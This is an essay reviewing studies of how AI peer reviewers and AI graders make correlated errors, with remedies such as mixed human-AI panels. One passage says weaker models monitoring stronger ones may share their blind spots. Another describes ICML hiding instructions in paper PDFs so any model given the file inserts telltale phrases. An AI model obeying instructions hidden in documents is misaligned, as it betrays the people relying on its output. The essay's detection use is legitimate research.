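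Researchers paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another. The two criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from two AI reviews, compared with about 3% of pairs from two human reviews.

Part of that sevenfold gap arises because the overlap rate is calculated over pairs of criticisms, and human reviews contain more criticisms. They averaged 8.8, while AI reviews, which the researchers capped at five, averaged 4.2. If two human reviews with nine criticisms each have three in common, that is 3 matches out of 81 pairs, or 4%. If two AI reviews with four criticisms each also have three in common, that is 3 matches out of 16 pairs, or 19%. In this example, the AI reviews share three-quarters of their criticisms and the human reviews share a third, which is a big difference but less than sevenfold.

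The share of a human referee's criticisms that someone else also raises is easier to interpret.

| Who else reviews the paper | Comments on the same part of the paper | Makes the same criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Another human | 43.8% | 25.8% |
| One AI reviewer | 64.2% | 27.1% |
| Three AI reviewers | 83.0% | 46.3% |

One AI reviewer therefore resembles a human referee about as much as another human does. Three AI reviewers together find most of the parts of a paper that concerned the referee, but they make fewer than half of the referee's criticisms.

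Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, measured the similarity of whole reviews. Among all 75,800 ICLR 2026 reviews, those that Pangram labelled fully AI-generated had an average embedding similarity of 0.486 across different papers, compared with 0.467 for the rest. The difference was small, but it was much larger when they generated new reviews of 60 ICLR papers themselves. AI reviews of the same paper then scored 0.882, against 0.811 for human ones. The simulation used one prompt, whereas real reviewers use different prompts and models and sometimes add their own notes.

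The simulated reviews were also repetitive. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers. The most common phrases in the real reviews appeared in reviews of fewer than 1% of papers.

The AI reviewers' scores correlated with one another at 0.49 but with human scores at 0.15. By the formula for the effective number of judges, three reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.49 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. If the AI reviewers' scores had correlated because they all recognized good work, they should have matched the human scores better.

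Baumann and colleagues also tested how well scores predicted ICLR's decisions on 8,015 papers with at least one human review and one AI review. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for AI scores. They present this as a drawback of relying on similar models, but I think it is weak evidence of one. Most of these papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of several scores is less noisy than a single score. The people who made the decisions had also read the reviews, so the test measures how closely they followed each kind of score, not how accurate the scores were.

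### What do AI reviewers catch that people miss?

In the study by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, about 26% of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review. The scientists rated 82% of these as correct, and 48% as correct, significant and well supported. So roughly one in eight AI criticisms met all three criteria and made a point that no human reviewer had made.

Some of the new points came from work that referees rarely have time for. GPT-5.2 read the code submitted with a physics paper and found that the text did not make clear which version of the central formula the researchers had used. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed and said that checking code regularly would take too long.

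The AI reviewers also made more mistakes. The scientists judged 92% of the best human referees' criticisms to be correct, compared with 82% to 86% for the three models. Claude criticized a paper on air pollution for ignoring a known bias in climate models, but the paper had seven lines explaining how it corrected for that bias. The most common complaint about the models was that they lacked knowledge of a field's norms. Journals had accepted all 82 papers, so the study can't show whether AI reviewers would catch flaws that should get a paper rejected.

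*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a full-scale trial at the AAAI conference, in which an AI system wrote one clearly labelled review, with no score, for each of 22,977 papers. The reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. Of the reviewers and senior committee members who answered a survey, 47% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught.

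Opinions about a review don't measure how many errors it finds, so Biswas and colleagues had a model insert 783 errors into papers from the previous year's conference. Their system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single simple prompt. It did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on those about a paper's significance (45%). The same team built the system and designed the test, and they used another model to determine which errors the reviews had found.

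They had no human reviewers look for the same errors, but Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine learning conference that included people. Only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw the researchers had inserted, while GPT-4 could find certain flaws. A model with different blind spots could therefore help.

### Models that grade other models

AI developers face a similar problem, because they often use one model to grade the answers of another. A grader that shares the other model's mistakes will mark them as correct.

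*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a larger set of 349 models, with more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had made them.

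Some of this agreement may be harmless. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will agree on an answer that counts as an error, which would also help explain why better models agree more. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, perhaps to people too, but the study had no human answers for comparison.

Errors shared by a grader and the model it grades distort the grade. Suppose a grader gets 80 of 100 questions right and a weaker model gets 60 right, with both right on 55 and both wrong on 15. If the developer uses the grader's answers as the key, the weaker model gets credit for the 55, plus any of the 15 where it gave the same wrong answer as the grader. If their wrong answers match on 33% of the 15, the weaker model gains 5 points and scores 60, its true score. If they match on 60%, it gains 9 and scores 64.

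Kim, Garg and colleagues found this pattern in real graders, which overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. The graders also underrated stronger models, because a grader can't recognize a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues report that concurrent work by Goel and colleagues (2025), which used a different measure of similarity, also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that graders favored models like themselves.

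Underrating stronger models is a problem for AI oversight because people may have to rely on older or weaker models to check newer ones. A model monitoring another for dangerous behaviour could have similar blind spots, but these experiments tested only multiple-choice questions and job applications.

Models from different companies also make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which would make the three together about as informative as 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

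That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0). If two people both put the chance of heads at 50% on a series of coin tosses, their errors are always identical, although neither has made a mistake. Forecasters who share no bias will still have correlated errors on this measure, and Spiro didn't calculate the correlation between individual people on the same questions.

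Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The Metaculus crowd moved toward the models' answers, but this shift disappeared once Spiro accounted for the crowd's drift toward the truth. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated. It also used forecasts from early 2023, when few people relied on chatbots, and a crowd that was much more accurate than the models.

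### Shared style and shared error

Shared error clearly doesn't require shared style, since the forecasting and multiple-choice studies involved no prose. Jiang and colleagues found that chatbots from different companies give similar answers to open-ended requests, but those requests had no right answer, so the finding concerns similarity in wording and ideas rather than shared error.

None of these studies shows that reviews which read alike also miss the same flaws. Baumann and colleagues measured how similar reviews were and how useful their scores were, but didn't check whether the papers with the most similar reviews received the worst decisions. Kim, Yoon and colleagues could have come closer, because they recorded which criticisms overlapped and which were correct. They found that AI criticisms were about as likely to be correct when they matched a human's (84%) as when they didn't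 (82%). Their main results don't include how often two models made the same incorrect criticism.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The best-supported remedy is a mixed panel of human and AI reviewers. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, an AI reviewer and a human made the same point in 5.1% of pairs, close to the rate for two humans. An editor who replaces one of three referees with a model therefore loses little variety and gains a check of the code. Replacing all three loses over half of the specific criticisms that human referees would have made.

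Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. If three AI reviewers each raised 27% of a human's points, and did so independently of one another, together they would raise about 61%. The GPT, Claude and Gemini reviewers together raised 46%. In the multiple-choice data, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. Hodel and West found that groups of differing models degraded less than a single model when trained on their own output, but their experiment didn't test judgment.

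Reviewers could also write down their own judgment before they consult a model. No published trial seems to have compared this with consulting the model first. Kim, Deng and colleagues describe the closest study, a randomized study of over 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025 in which a model commented on reviews that people had already written. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their text, and judges who didn't know which version was which found the revised reviews more informative. The study wasn't designed to find out whether the reviews became more alike.

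An AI review without a score, like AAAI's, may also leave more of the judgment to people. Only 14% of the AAAI reviewers who answered the survey said the AI review had changed their evaluation. The true share may be higher, since most people who wrote with a biased assistant didn't notice its bias.

Two conferences designed trials for 2026 that should be more informative, according to Baumann and colleagues. NeurIPS randomly assigned reviewers to work alone, with open-ended help from a model, or with structured help, and had senior reviewers assess the results without knowing which group had produced them. The language-processing conference EMNLP showed AI reviews only to authors, after they had replied to the human reviews, so that the AI reviews couldn't influence decisions.

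Bans work only partly. ICML hid instructions in the PDFs of papers under its ban, so that a model given the file would insert two telltale phrases in its review. This caught about 1.5% of the reviews, though the survey suggests that models helped write far more. The ban still reduced AI use. A rule that lets reviewers use AI only for polishing is harder to enforce. Saha and colleagues calculate that a 3% error rate at a conference with 75,000 reviews could mean 2,250 false accusations.

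Developers who use models as graders can check them more simply, because many of their test questions have known answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues advise checking each grader against those answers separately for every model it grades, since a grader that scores one company's model accurately may score another's too high.
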